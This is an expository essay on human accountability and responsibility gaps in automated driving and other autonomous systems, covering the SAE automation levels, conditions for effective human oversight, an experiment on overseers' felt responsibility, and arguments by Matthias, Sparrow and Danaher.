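# What human accountability requires in automated driving and other autonomous systems

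## Accountability and the human roles in automated driving

Automated driving uses hardware and software to do part or all of the driving of a road vehicle. The systems range from ones that steer and brake while a person watches the road to taxis with nobody at the wheel. People have a part in all of them. They supervise, stand by, give advice from a control room, write the software, decide when to release it and set the rules it must meet. After a crash, victims, courts and investigators want to know which of these people should explain what happened, whether anyone did wrong and who should pay. Aircraft, ships, weapons and AI agents that act with little human input raise the same questions.

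In an invented case, a car is travelling along a motorway with a system switched on that steers and controls speed. The driver's job is to watch the road. A van has broken down in the lane ahead. The system does not slow the car, the driver brakes too late, and the collision injures the van's driver. The car's driver says afterwards that the system had handled traffic well for an hour and gave no warning. The carmaker refers to the page in the owner's manual about keeping watch. The software supplier says its object-detection program met the carmaker's specification. The regulator says the car passed every required test, none of which involved a stopped van.

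All four statements could be true, and the van's driver would still have no answer. Part of the difficulty is that "responsible" has several senses. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart distinguished responsibility by role, cause, capacity and liability. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, revised the list for AI. They separate culpability, two forms of accountability (one between persons, one that officials owe the public) and a duty to act well in future, and they pair each with a "responsibility gap" that may arise when nobody can fairly bear it. They treat compensation as one of the purposes of blame, but in automated driving it is more useful to treat the duty to pay separately, because the person who pays is often not the person who did wrong.

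### Four senses of responsibility

Accountability is the obligation to explain and justify what happened, and one's own part in it, to someone entitled to ask. Mark Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), described it as a relationship between an actor and a forum in which the actor has to explain and justify their conduct, the forum can question them and judge the answer, and the actor may suffer or benefit as a result. A forum can be a court, a superior, a parliament, an audit office or a journalist. It need not employ the actor or have given them a task, as when a court questions a driver. The consequences may be formal, such as a fine, or informal, such as having to explain oneself in front of television cameras. A body other than the forum may impose them. An ombudsman who exposes a failure, for example, usually leaves the penalty to someone else. Bovens requires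 only that consequences be possible, so a carmaker that gives a court a full explanation has rendered account even if the court finds nothing to punish.

This definition excludes much of what people call accountability. If the carmaker put its crash statistics on its website, Bovens would call that transparency, since no particular body is examining the figures. A press statement about the van doesn't qualify either, because the company chose whether to make it and what to put in it. *Two Concepts of Accountability* also distinguishes the relationship from accountability as a virtue, a quality that people praise in organisations and that a company can advertise without ever facing a forum.

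Bovens was writing about the institutions and officials of the European Union. Applying the definition to a private motorist stretches it slightly, because a motorist has no standing duty to report on their driving and faces a forum only when something has gone wrong. The extension seems reasonable, since Bovens allows the actor to be an individual or an organisation and counts obligations that arise only after a failure.

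Culpability is being open to blame or punishment for a wrong one could have avoided, and a good excuse removes it. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci give intention, foreseeability and control as its traditional conditions. Whether people in automated cars meet these conditions is a large subject in itself. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci defend blaming people who do meet them, because blame expresses the feelings of those who have suffered a wrong, supports shared norms and discourages repetition. They also observe that people have reason to want accountability, unlike culpability, because explaining oneself to others is part of living among them.

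Liability is a legal duty to pay compensation. It often accompanies culpability but can exist without it. In some legal systems, a manufacturer must pay for harm from a defective product even if no one was careless.

Forward-looking duties concern future harm. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci call the duty to promote shared goals such as safety "active responsibility". In their example, an engineer or manager fails in this duty by considering only the technical benefits of a system. Accountability concerns past conduct, although Bovens adds that it also serves a preventive purpose.

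One person can bear any of these without the others. Suppose the van was stopped just beyond the crest of a hill, and the driver was watching the road and braked as soon as it came into view. The driver owes the police an explanation and can give a good one, so the driver is accountable but not culpable. The carmaker may have to compensate the van's driver even if its staff took every reasonable care, in which case it is liable but not culpable. Suppose instead that a manager at the carmaker had read test reports about missed stationary vehicles and released the software anyway to meet a launch date. The manager is culpable, but the company will probably pay. If no court or investigator has the power to question the manager, the manager is not accountable in Bovens's sense either. An engineer who joins the company a month after the crash bears no blame and owes no money, but has a duty from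 the first day to help correct the fault.

### What the SAE levels change for the person in the car

The driver's duties in this case depend on the kind of system that was running. The usual vocabulary comes from *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), which the engineering association SAE International wrote jointly with the International Organization for Standardization. It sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 (none) to 5 (full), according to how the system and the person divide the driving task. That task includes steering, controlling speed, watching the surroundings, reacting to what appears, planning manoeuvres and signalling, but not choosing the destination. A level applies to the feature in use, not the whole car, so a person's role can change several times in one trip. Across the six levels, the person in the driver's seat is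 either a driver, a user on standby or a passenger.

At Levels 0 to 2 the person is the driver. A Level 1 system either steers or controls speed. A Level 2 system (partial automation) does both, but it can recognise and react to only some of the objects and events on the road. The supervising driver therefore has to watch throughout and step in without waiting for an alert. The driver in the van case was in this position.

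At Level 3, conditional automation, the system performs the whole driving task within set limits and the person may look away. SAE International calls this person the "fallback-ready user". The user does not have to monitor anything but must remain receptive, in the way that people notice a fire alarm when it sounds without having watched it. The user must respond to a takeover request, which is a signal to resume driving, and to an evident failure such as a burst tyre. SAE International does not expect the user to notice a less obvious failure, such as the glass falling out of a side mirror.

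At Level 4, high driving automation, the system also handles its own failures, if necessary by bringing the vehicle to a stable stop. Anyone in the driver's seat is a passenger and may sleep. The vehicle can therefore operate driverless, with nobody on board driving or ready to take over. A Level 5 system does the same without restrictions on place, weather or time of day, except in conditions that a human driver could not handle either.

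The set limits are the system's "operational design domain", the conditions in which the manufacturer designed it to work. One of SAE International's examples is slow traffic on a motorway in fair weather with good lane markings; another is a military base by daylight at no more than 25 miles an hour. Systems at Levels 3 and 4 check these limits themselves and prevent use outside them. The definition of Level 2 includes no such safeguard, so the supervising driver must judge whether the road suits the system. The limits can also be imprecise. If lane lines fade for a short stretch, a Level 3 system may continue by using a digital map or the car in front as a guide, and issue a takeover request only if the lines stay hidden for longer.

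SAE International expects a Level 3 system to keep driving for "at least several seconds" after a takeover request, and elsewhere requires sufficient time for an appropriate response. Neither phrase sets an exact time that an engineer or a court could apply. If the user does nothing, the system may stop in its lane, or pull onto the shoulder where the shoulder is clear, but the definition does not require it to reach a safe stop in every case.

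Newer rules appear to go further on this point. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that a United Nations forum on vehicle standards adopted the first global regulations for automated driving in June 2026. According to a supplier's summary, AUTOCRYPT's *The UN GTR for ADS*, a system that relies on a standby user must check that the user is ready before it hands over control, and must bring the vehicle to a safe state if the user fails to respond. This would reduce the burden on the user, whose lapse would no longer be enough to cause a crash if the system worked as the rules require. The FIA, an international federation of motoring clubs, argued in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* that responsibility should not pass to the user while the system is driving.

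Whose task it was to detect the van depends on the level of automation. At Level 2, it was the driver's. At Level 3, the same person could have been reading a newspaper without neglecting anything, because detecting the van would have been the system's task until it issued a takeover request. At Level 4, the person would have had no part in the driving.

These roles, however, describe what the designers intended. SAE International calls the levels technical rather than legal. The manufacturer assigns the level, because no practical test could establish it. A standby user who falls asleep or a driver who ignores the road still holds that role. The level is therefore good evidence of what the manufacturer expected of the person, but it is no evidence that the person knew of that expectation or could meet it.

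There are reasons to doubt that people know this. Kim, Novakazi and colleagues (2026), in *A Taxonomic Odyssey*, reviewed criticism of the levels and held a workshop with seven experts. The workshop was too small to prove much, but the earlier research they cite supports the same doubt. Consumers found only the lowest and highest levels clear. Before any Level 3 car was on sale in Europe, 92 per cent of European consumers believed that they could already buy a self-driving car. Drivers felt less responsible for driving safely when a system's name contained "auto" instead of "assist". Specialists can also make mistakes with the levels. Kim and colleagues place lane keeping assistance at Level 1, but SAE International leaves it out of the levels because it intervenes only momentarily. Germany's Federal Highway Research Institute has proposed talking to the public about assisted, automated and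 autonomous driving instead. Those modes match the roles of driver, standby user and passenger fairly closely, and their role is what people in the car most need to know. However, Kim and colleagues doubt that a clearly better scheme is easy to devise.

### The people who may have to answer

People outside the car can also make decisions that contribute to a crash. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci describe a network around a single automated car that includes the driver, the carmaker, separate firms for digital systems and machine learning, other drivers whose data feed the software, and agencies for standards, traffic and licensing. The table shows what the main parties can affect and when.

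| Person | What this person can affect | When |
|---|---|---|
| Supervising driver | Whether to use the system on this road; steering and braking | Throughout the trip, up to the moment of impact |
| User on standby | Whether to switch the system on; staying awake and able to drive; taking over | Before switching on, and after a takeover request or evident failure |
| Safety driver (an employee who watches a test vehicle) | Correcting the vehicle's errors | During test drives |
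| Remote operator who advises | Information, a new path, permission to proceed | When the vehicle meets a situation it cannot manage |
| Remote operator who drives | Steering, braking and acceleration over a data link | In real time, while the link works |
| Dispatcher | Checking that a driverless vehicle is fit for service; starting and ending its service | Before and after each period of service |
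| Engineer | What the system detects, where it will run, how early it alerts the user | During design and testing, and later through updates |
| Manager | Release dates, staffing, test budgets, the response to reports of faults | Before release and as long as the vehicles are in use |
| Regulator | What companies must prove, and whether vehicles may stay on the road | Before approval, and when evidence of danger appears |

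Some of these roles are easy to confuse. A safety driver in a vehicle that the manufacturer classes as Level 4 may have to watch the road as closely as any supervising driver. SAE International still applies the Level 4 label because it describes the product the company intends to sell, so someone who reads only the label could mistake the safety driver for a passenger.

Remote work similarly divides into advising a vehicle and driving it. In one of SAE International's examples, a driverless vehicle stops for an object in its lane, and a remote adviser looks through the cameras, identifies it as an empty bag and tells the vehicle to proceed. The system still does all the driving. If the object turns out to be solid, the adviser misjudged it but never controlled the steering or brakes. A remote driver controls both and can overrule the system. One employee may do both jobs in the same shift,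 so an investigator would need to establish which one they were doing at the time.

Passengers have very little control over the vehicle. A passenger in a Level 4 vehicle may ask the system to disengage, but the system may delay doing so, whereas Level 2 and Level 3 systems disengage immediately when the person asks to drive.

Engineers and managers work on a longer timescale than anyone on the road. The driver in the van case had a few seconds and could only brake or steer. The supplier's engineers had months to change how the software treats stationary objects, and the carmaker's managers could have paid for more tests or delayed the launch, but none of them could have helped on the day of the crash. Their main duties are therefore forward-looking, and the 2026 UN rules formalize some of them. According to UN News, the rules include common safety requirements and a shared method for validating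 vehicles. According to AUTOCRYPT, manufacturers must show before deployment that a system is at least as safe as a competent human driver, and the rules also cover monitoring once vehicles are in use. These duties fall on the manufacturer, which must still decide which employees will carry them out.

A regulator can be both a forum and an actor. As a forum, it can question the carmaker about the crash and order changes. It becomes an actor when a parliament or a court asks it why none of its tests involved a stopped van. Replying that the car met the rules will not be enough if the regulator had the power to change them.

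## What a person must have before it is fair to hold them to account

The driver in the van case had a duty to watch the road, but blame is fair only if the driver was able to do so. That depends on the brakes, the view ahead, what the driver knew about the system and how long anyone can concentrate on a road where nothing happens. Philosophers, a European expert group and researchers on human oversight have each listed what a person needs to be held to account fairly. Their lists overlap a good deal but treat motivation differently.

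### Control and knowledge

Philosophers usually name two conditions for being morally responsible for an action, that is, open to praise or blame for it. According to *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the person must have had enough control over the action (the control condition) and known enough about it (the epistemic condition). Each condition is necessary, and together they are sufficient.

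The same encyclopedia's *Moral Responsibility* describes one standard account, on which control means that the person could have done otherwise. A driver whose brakes fail has no such control. The encyclopedia's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* lists three conditions for responsibility: a causal connection between the person and the outcome, knowledge of the possible consequences, and freedom to choose. The first and third in effect divide control into influencing events and being able to decide. This division is useful for automation because a person can have one without the other. A driver may freely decide to brake when the pedal doesn't work, or may have working brakes but be asleep.

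The knowledge condition is harder to apply. Philosophers disagree over whether people must be aware that their conduct is wrong or need only have been capable of seeing it, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Conditions of Moral Responsibility* explains. Suppose the driver in the van case had never learned that the system could miss stationary vehicles. If blame requires actual awareness, the driver has an excuse. If the capacity for awareness is enough, it matters whether the driver could have found out and whether it is reasonable to expect a motorist to study the manual. The second view seems closer to how people ordinarily judge carelessness, since careless people often don't have the danger in mind. On that view, whether blame is fair also depends partly on what the carmaker told its customers.

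Some philosophers regard knowledge as part of control rather than a separate condition for responsibility, according to *Notes to The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility*. The difference matters little after a crash, because a driver who could not have known about the danger has an excuse on either view.

### What the European expert group asked for

In 2019 the European Commission set up a group of 14 experts on the ethics of automated vehicles. Its members included philosophers, lawyers, transport engineers and a traffic psychologist (Santoni de Sio, 2021, *The European Commission report on ethics of connected and automated vehicles*). They spoke for themselves, not for the Commission. Their report, *Ethics of Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Bonnefon, Černy and colleagues, 2020), makes 20 recommendations. Recommendations 17 to 19 deal with what people need before others can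 fairly hold them responsible.

Recommendation 17 concerns ability and motivation. The group observed that people can know their obligations and still be unable or unwilling to meet them. Developers and users may lack the skills. Employees may think nobody values ethical concerns, or fear losing their jobs if they raise one. The group therefore asked companies to reward people who take responsibility, and asked policymakers to adapt driver training and licensing to the new tasks. It took aviation's safety culture as a model but accepted that legislation alone cannot create one.

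Recommendation 18 covers accountability and sets three requirements for a fair system:

- Formal and informal forums must exist in which people can ask and answer questions about how companies design vehicles and how people use them.
- The people involved must know in advance that they may have to explain and justify what the system did.
- The system must not be too complex, opaque or unpredictable, and these people must have enough insight into how it works and their own part in it.

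Bovens's definition of accountability requires only a forum to which the person must answer. A motorist who first learns from a police officer that they were supposed to be supervising the car is accountable under this definition, but the expert group would consider this unfair.

Bonnefon and colleagues say manufacturers must ensure that some of their developers have the technical competence to explain the system and know that others may ask them to. Otherwise, a carmaker might exploit the requirement about complexity by arguing that nobody should have to explain software that nobody could explain. They also require that someone be able to explain the vehicle's behaviour through the choices of at least one person, although not every action of the vehicle needs a causal link to an individual human action. Theorists of meaningful human control call a similar idea tracing.

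Recommendation 19 covers culpability, where the stakes for the individual are higher. People must know that they could face blame or punishment for their own mistakes, and they must have had a fair opportunity to acquire the knowledge, capacities, skills and motivation to avoid them. The group uses the term scapegoating for imposing culpability on someone who had no such opportunity. Its examples are blaming a user for a crash after a split-second handover of control and blaming an individual developer for a choice the employer made.

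The requirement is for an opportunity, so a driver who ignored good training has no excuse. The same reasoning explains why motivation is included. Not caring about safety is hardly a defence, but an engineer who loses a promotion for reporting a fault has not had a fair opportunity to stay motivated. If the engineer says nothing the next time, the manager who withheld the promotion shares the blame.

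The group's most demanding recommendation is that policymakers and companies should not deploy technology that does not fit the human capacity available. Suppose a driverless taxi company plans to have one employee monitor 20 cars. Under this recommendation, the company would first need grounds for thinking that one person can do that. Without them, it would have to hire more staff, change the software or keep the cars off the road. Telling the employee to concentrate harder would not be enough. However, the group does not say how to measure capacity or who should decide that it is too low, and the words "sufficient" and "fair" leave companies a lot of room for interpretation.

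### Four conditions for effective oversight

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) give more exact conditions in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*. They conclude that a person who supervises an AI system needs four things to reduce its risks.

**Causal power** is the ability to exert sufficient influence over the relevant part of the world, which in oversight means the system or its effects. Someone who can only watch lacks it, as does someone whose controls only seem to make a difference ("pseudo-options"). What counts as sufficient depends on the task. A person working beside a factory robot may need a stop button, whereas a person checking an AI tool that assesses university applications may only need to be able to disregard its output and report the problem.

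**Epistemic access** means that the overseer has "sufficient knowledge of their decision situation". They must be able to recognise the risk and know which action would reduce it, but they need not know everything about the system.

**Self-control** means that the person can decide on any course of action open to them and carry it out. Drugs, a seizure or severe lack of sleep can remove it. So can a job so dull that a normal person's mind wanders. Sterz and colleagues give the example of monitoring a fleet of autonomous vehicles. A person can act very quickly and still have self-control. Sterz and colleagues count someone who reflexively slams a stop button to save a coworker as self-controlled, although they accept that some would not call this a decision.

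**Fitting intentions** are those that suit the role. An overseer must want to reduce risks while giving due weight to the interests of users and others.

The first three conditions together match the philosophical account of moral responsibility. Causal power and self-control make up the control condition, and epistemic access is the knowledge condition. A person who has all three could have seen the danger and done something that would have helped. If they did nothing, they have none of the usual excuses. Sterz and colleagues summarize their view as "Effectiveness = Moral Responsibility + Fitting Intentions".

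The fourth condition is necessary because a responsible person can still do the job badly on purpose. Sterz and colleagues imagine a racist who oversees a university admissions system and overturns its high rankings of people of colour. This person has power, knowledge and self-control, and so is fully responsible, but the oversight fails because its purpose was to prevent unfairness. Bad intentions strengthen the case for blame, whereas a lack of power, knowledge or self-control weakens it. A company that wants safe operation should check for all four conditions, but someone deciding whether an overseer can fairly be blamed should look first at power, knowledge and self-control.

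All four conditions are matters of degree, and Sterz and colleagues leave open how much is enough in a given setting. They also list circumstances that can help or hinder an overseer, such as training, exhaustion and time pressure, and they count accountability as both a help and a hindrance. People who expect to explain themselves may pay more attention, but an overseer who has to file a report after every override may let a bad output stand to avoid the paperwork. Anyone who creates the forums that the European group recommended would have to consider this, for example by asking for explanations of some decisions not to intervene.

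### The bored driver and the dead stop button

The driver in the van case has causal power as long as the brakes work and the van comes into view early enough. The driver knows that a stationary van is dangerous, but perhaps not that the system may ignore it. The driver's intentions are good, since nobody wants to hit a van. Self-control is the doubtful condition after an hour of uneventful motorway driving. If no normal driver could have stayed attentive for that long, then on Sterz and colleagues' account the driver was not morally responsible for missing the van. Experiments on attention and takeover are needed to find out whether a normal driver could have. The case for blame would be stronger if the driver had picked up a phone, because the driver could probably have left it alone despite being bored.

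The moment one examines also matters. Sterz and colleagues give intoxication as one way of losing self-control, yet few people would excuse a drunk driver for having little of it at the moment of impact. This is presumably because the driver met all three conditions earlier, when deciding to drink and then drive. The bored driver also made an earlier decision, to switch the system on, but that decision supports blame only if the driver could have known how quickly attention might fade.

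Suppose a repair contractor has left the stop button disconnected on a driverless shuttle with an attendant aboard. A pedestrian steps out, and the attendant presses the button in time, but the shuttle does not stop. The attendant had self-control and good intentions and recognised the danger, but had no causal power and did not know it. Blaming the attendant would be scapegoating, though the attendant still owes investigators an explanation. The contractor may well be culpable, and so may a manager who cancelled the routine test of the button.

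The answer would be less clear if the attendant had discovered the fault that morning and started work anyway. The attendant could then have prevented the crash by refusing to run the shuttle. Whether refusing was a realistic choice depends on how the employer treats people who refuse, which is the kind of problem Recommendation 17 addresses.

A technician could fix the button in a few minutes, but the bored driver's problem is harder to fix because it comes from the task itself. Fixing it would mean changing the system's design or how long anyone has to supervise it.

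### Fewer choices and felt responsibility

Designers can prevent some human errors by blocking dangerous options, but this leaves the overseer with less to decide. In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) tested how this affects overseers' sense of responsibility. They recruited 274 participants online, who each watched ten 40-second videos of a simulated delivery drone. Near the end of each video, a signal warned of a critical situation, such as strong wind or a broken propeller. Ten seconds later the video stopped and six actions appeared, including landing at once and flying higher. Participants had seven seconds to choose one. One group could select any of the six. For the other groups, a simulated AI system greyed out all but four, two or one.

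Faas, Bergs and colleagues (2024) give a fuller account of the same experiment in *Give Me a Choice*. In each of the first nine rounds, one action would save the drone, and the AI always left that action selectable. In the tenth round, every action led to a crash, so all participants experienced at least one crash before they answered questions about responsibility.

Participants with only one option felt less responsible for the crash than those with two, four or six. The number of options made no significant difference among people who had at least two. Those with one option also saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the crash and felt they knew less about it. Ratings of the developer's responsibility did not differ between the groups. Whether ratings of the AI system's responsibility differed is less clear, because the abstract reports no change but the results section reports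 a significant difference between people with one option and people with six.

The group with one option also made the most accurate decisions, but the only action they could select was the correct one, so they could fail only by rejecting it or running out of time. Over nine rounds, people with two options were not significantly more accurate than people with four or six. *Give Me a Choice* also reports a separate regression in which people with six options were about 15 percentage points less accurate than people with two in the first round, but this gap had almost closed by the ninth. Removing some of the bad options therefore brought little lasting benefit in this task. Faas and colleagues acknowledge that performance clearly improved only when participants had no real choice left, and that it is then questionable why a human should be involved.

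They conclude that designers can remove ineffective options without reducing felt responsibility, provided that some meaningful choice remains. The tenth round gives some reason to doubt this. Nobody could have saved the drone in that round, so by Sterz and colleagues' definition nobody had causal power over the crash, and all the available actions were pseudo-options. Yet people with several pseudo-options felt more responsible than people with one. The nine earlier rounds, in which choices did matter, may have influenced these answers. But the result is consistent with the idea that people feel responsible when they appear to have a choice, whether or not they have one. If so, a company could make its operators feel responsible by adding useless buttons. Faas and colleagues warn that designers may be tempted to do this, and say that such oversight should not satisfy legal requirements.

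How responsible people feel is therefore weak evidence of how responsible they are, since a driver may feel no responsibility after being careless or a great deal when blameless. The measure was also crude, because participants only rated their agreement with one statement, "I was responsible for the crash of the drone", which could mean that they caused the crash or that they deserved blame for it. They were not trained operators, and nobody could get hurt.

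The experiment has some bearing on fitting intentions. Faas and colleagues found that people with one option considered the work less meaningful than people with two or six, and the gap widened over the rounds. Enjoyment of the task, their measure of motivation, did not differ. A typical session lasted 40 minutes, so the experiment cannot show how years of approving a machine's only suggestion would affect someone's commitment to the job.

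### Green's objection and the case for testing

The four conditions describe what an overseer needs, but a policy can require oversight without providing any of it. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) examines 41 policies from around the world and identifies two problems. First, people often cannot provide the oversight these policies require. They miss a system's errors and sometimes override it when it is right, and training does not reliably help. Second, the policies legitimise flawed systems. Once a person is formally in charge, an agency can present a faulty algorithm as safe, and the agency and its supplier can avoid answering for the harm, which leaves the overseer as the obvious person to blame.

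Green was writing about governments, where an official typically has a file to read before deciding. A person supervising a vehicle has much less time, so the objection probably applies at least as strongly. Green has continued to raise it. The Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025) reports that Green told the Financial Times that the people who review Gmail account bans have many cases and a tight schedule.

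Green proposes moving the burden from the individual overseer to the institution. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm at all and show empirical evidence that the proposed human oversight works. It could then adopt the algorithm only if the public reviewed and approved this justification through a democratic process. Under this proposal, a city that wanted driverless buses with remote monitors would have to publish evidence that the monitors notice failures in time, and get public approval before buying the buses.

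Sterz and colleagues accept that critics have found serious problems with human oversight, but they consider the evidence mixed and cite studies in which operators caught a system's errors. They argue against dismissing it before anyone has specified what makes it effective. Once the conditions for effective oversight are specific, a company or regulator can test for them before deployment.

Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation*, compare two ways of testing compliance with the EU's AI Act, which requires effective human oversight of high-risk systems. An auditor can use a checklist that asks, for example, whether there is a stop button and whether the overseer has had training. This costs little, but an overseer could pass and still miss every error. An auditor can instead have overseers monitor the system for a set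 period, and record whether they detect its mistakes and intervene correctly. This measures how effective the oversight is, but it requires specialist staff and money, the results may not carry over to other settings, and the company may need to repeat the study after each software update or change of personnel. Langer and colleagues suggest combining the two, with an experiment where the checklist gives no clear answer.

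*READY or Not* (2026) applies similar thinking to AI agents in businesses. It proposes evaluating the agent and its human reviewers together and reporting their joint reliability, the reviewers' workload and the cost. The reviewers' success rate must be either measured or openly stated as an assumption. Stating an assumption is weaker than testing, but it gives others a specific claim to challenge.

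Green and the advocates of testing partly agree, since Green's first stage requires evidence. Testing resolves the first objection wherever overseers pass. It resolves the second only if failing the test has consequences, which is why the European group's demand not to deploy unsuitable technology is important. Experiments cannot replace Green's second stage because they cannot show how many missed failures the public should accept.

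Tests of supervising drivers also have limits. Dangerous failures are rare on real roads, so researchers have to stage them, and a driver who knows that a researcher is watching is probably more alert than when driving home from work. Intentions are even harder to test, because people being tested have good reason to behave well.

Even an imperfect test could change who deserves blame after a crash. If a company's trials had shown that a third of the people monitoring its vehicles remotely missed a certain kind of failure, and the company deployed them anyway, it could not easily blame the next miss on one employee.

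## Responsibility gaps and the dispute over whether they exist

It is harder to say who deserves blame for a crash when nobody had a warning than when a company ignored its own trial results. Suppose a driverless taxi hits a cyclist shortly before sunset and breaks the cyclist's leg. The company had recently fitted new camera lenses, which show a faint second image of an object when the sun is low. It had also retrained its detection software on recordings from the fleet, and the software had learned to filter out faint double images as glare. Either change alone would have been harmless. Engineers tested each one thoroughly but had no reason to test the two together at sunset, so nobody was careless and no individual could have predicted the crash.

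This case may contain a responsibility gap, because it would be unfair to blame any of the people involved. Da Silva (2024), in *Responsibility gaps*, says a gap exists when leading theories of moral responsibility assign less responsibility than people strongly feel someone should bear. An absence of responsibility alone is not enough. No human is responsible for the movements of the planets, as Kiener (2024) observes in *AI and Responsibility*, and nobody expects anyone to be. If a falling branch had injured the cyclist, there would probably be no gap either. The taxi seems different because people built it and sent it out to earn money.

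### Matthias's argument

Andreas Matthias, who worked at the University of Kassel's computing centre, introduced the problem in *The responsibility gap* (2004). Matthias begins with ordinary machines. If a machine works as the manual specifies, the operator is responsible for what it does, and if it does not, the manufacturer is. The manual in effect transfers control, because it tells the operator what to expect. Someone who burns down a house with an ordinary candle is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the maker is. Learning machines upset this arrangement because neither party knows exactly what to expect. The argument has four steps:

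1. It is fair to hold a person responsible for what a machine does only if that person had enough control over it and knew the relevant facts.
2. Nobody can fully foresee or control what a learning machine does, because it changes its own rules in response to its surroundings.
3. It is therefore unfair to hold anyone responsible for some of the harm that learning machines cause.
4. Society cannot do without these machines, so it must find a way to deal with harm for which nobody is responsible.

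One of Matthias's examples is a lift that learns the traffic patterns of an office tower. It leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and the executive misses an expensive meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted this because the lift had adjusted its own settings since leaving the factory. In another example, a robot dog learns to gallop to save battery power and runs into a child.

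Matthias describes the loss of control as gradual. A programmer who writes every line of code can inspect and correct any of it. A neural network stores what it has learned as many numerical weights, and engineers can find out what it will do only by testing it. Reinforcement learning, in which a machine improves by trial and error, can continue after the machine enters service. Test results then soon go out of date, and the machine makes mistakes in service as part of learning. Matthias also doubts that human supervision can always fill the gap, since some machines have more information than their supervisors or act too fast for them.

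The taxi fits this description only in part. If the company freezes the software between updates, its engineers can test the exact version that will be on the road. They could have discovered how it treated double images, but they had no reason to look. How thoroughly engineers should test without such a reason is a question about reasonable care as much as about learning machines.

The company might also have known from its statistics that a small proportion of trips would end in injury. Matthias dismisses such figures in a footnote because they cannot guarantee that a machine will not err. This seems too quick, because managers could see from the figures that running the fleet would eventually injure somebody, even if nobody could have predicted the harm to this cyclist, and they controlled whether the fleet ran. In another footnote, Matthias accepts that a manufacturer may be responsible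 for selling lifts without properly advertising their dangers, but he treats this as a different point. Many later replies depend on whether it is different.

### Autonomous weapons and the wish to punish

Robert Sparrow applied a similar argument to war in *Killer Robots* (2007). In Sparrow's example, an autonomous aircraft deliberately bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender. The programmers may have taken every care and warned the buyers that the aircraft could choose the wrong targets. Sparrow argues that blaming the programmers for its choices would then be like blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home. The commanding officer accepted a risk by sending the aircraft, as officers do when they fire artillery that may miss, but Sparrow thinks the comparison fits badly when the weapon selects its own targets. Sparrow also does not see how anyone could hold the machine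 itself responsible.

Matthias assumes that society will keep its learning machines, whereas Sparrow concludes that using autonomous weapons would be unethical. His reason is that, in a just war, someone must be able to take responsibility for every death. Sparrow calls this the least that soldiers owe their enemies, and adds that grieving relatives are entitled to know who was responsible and why. Requiring a human to approve each attack would avoid the problem for a time, but combat may become too fast for human approval, and enemies can attack the communication links. The human may also rely on a machine's judgement, as when a fighter pilot fires at an aircraft that the display has wrongly marked as hostile. A remote operator who sees only what a taxi's software has labelled would be in a similar position.

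Sparrow accepts that nobody is responsible for some accidents, but objects to weapons for which this is typical. By that standard, a single unpredictable taxi crash is no reason to ban driverless taxis. If most of their crashes were like this one, that would be a reason for concern, but only investigations of real crashes can show whether they are.

Danaher (2016), in *Robots, law and the retribution gap*, separates two things an injured person may want: compensation and retribution, the punishment of someone who deserves it. To get compensation, claimants often have to show that the defendant should reasonably have foreseen the injury, which the cyclist could not do. Lawmakers can solve that problem fairly easily, for example with strict liability (a duty to pay regardless of fault) or a public insurance fund. On retribution, Danaher argues that people who suffer harm look for a culpable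 wrongdoer, that robots will cause more and more harm, and that neither the robots nor their makers will deserve punishment for it. The result is a "retribution gap", in which people want to punish someone but cannot find anyone who deserves it.

The evidence for the wish to punish is mostly psychological. Danaher cites experiments in which people punish those who break a group's norms even at a cost to themselves, and others in which they fit the punishment to the offender's blameworthiness rather than to how well it would deter. These experiments studied punishment in general, not crashes involving robots, so applying their findings to the taxi is a prediction. Danaher claims only that people will commonly want to punish someone when no one meets the conditions for deserving it, and does not object to robots or urge anyone to fill the gap.

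People may be at fault without deserving retribution more often than the taxi case suggests. Danaher reserves retributive blame for people who intended harm, were recklessly indifferent to it or were grossly negligent. An engineer who forgot one routine check could be blamed in the ordinary way but would not deserve retributive punishment. The retribution gap can therefore exist even when somebody was at fault.

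Tollon (2022), in *Responsibility gaps and the reactive attitudes*, considers people's anger at the machine itself. Tollon compares AI systems to small children, whom adults may correct but do not regard as fully responsible. On this view, anger at a self-driving car is natural but unfitting, so AI systems leave human practices of responsibility intact. Tollon also accepts that people do not stop feeling an emotion just because it is unfitting. Danaher's prediction could therefore still be right, and people who remain angry may direct their anger at whichever human was closest to the machine.

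### Four gaps and many hands

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci object that Matthias described only a gap in culpability. They add gaps in the other three kinds of responsibility they distinguish: moral accountability between persons, public accountability and active responsibility. Their examples of these gaps come mostly from outside driving and include a doctor who cannot explain a diagnosis made with AI, private contractors who could not or would not explain faults in American welfare systems, and soldiers with too little training to use a new weapon lawfully. The table gives the causes they identify, with examples from driving.

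| Gap | Cause | Driving example |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Many people contribute to a system that is hard to predict, so each may have a good excuse | Everyone at the taxi company took care, and nobody could foresee the crash |
| Moral accountability | Opaque software, long chains of decisions and trade secrets prevent people from understanding or explaining their own part | An engineer cannot tell the cyclist why the software ignored a visible bicycle |
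| Public accountability | Discretion passes from officials to technical experts and contractors, whom the public cannot easily question | A licensing agency relies on a contractor's confidential simulator and cannot explain why the taxi passed |
| Active responsibility | People do not know their duties to others, or lack the ability or motivation to fulfil them | A manager sincerely believes that cheap taxis benefit everyone and that side effects are someone else's concern |

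A remedy for one gap can leave the others open. Better tools for explaining software might let an engineer trace the crash to the double image within a day. The cyclist would get an explanation, but the engineer would be no more culpable, because nobody had that explanation before the crash. An insurance fund could pay the medical bills without anyone explaining the crash. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci warn against treating either remedy as a complete solution, and propose designing for meaningful human control, which they think could address all four gaps together.

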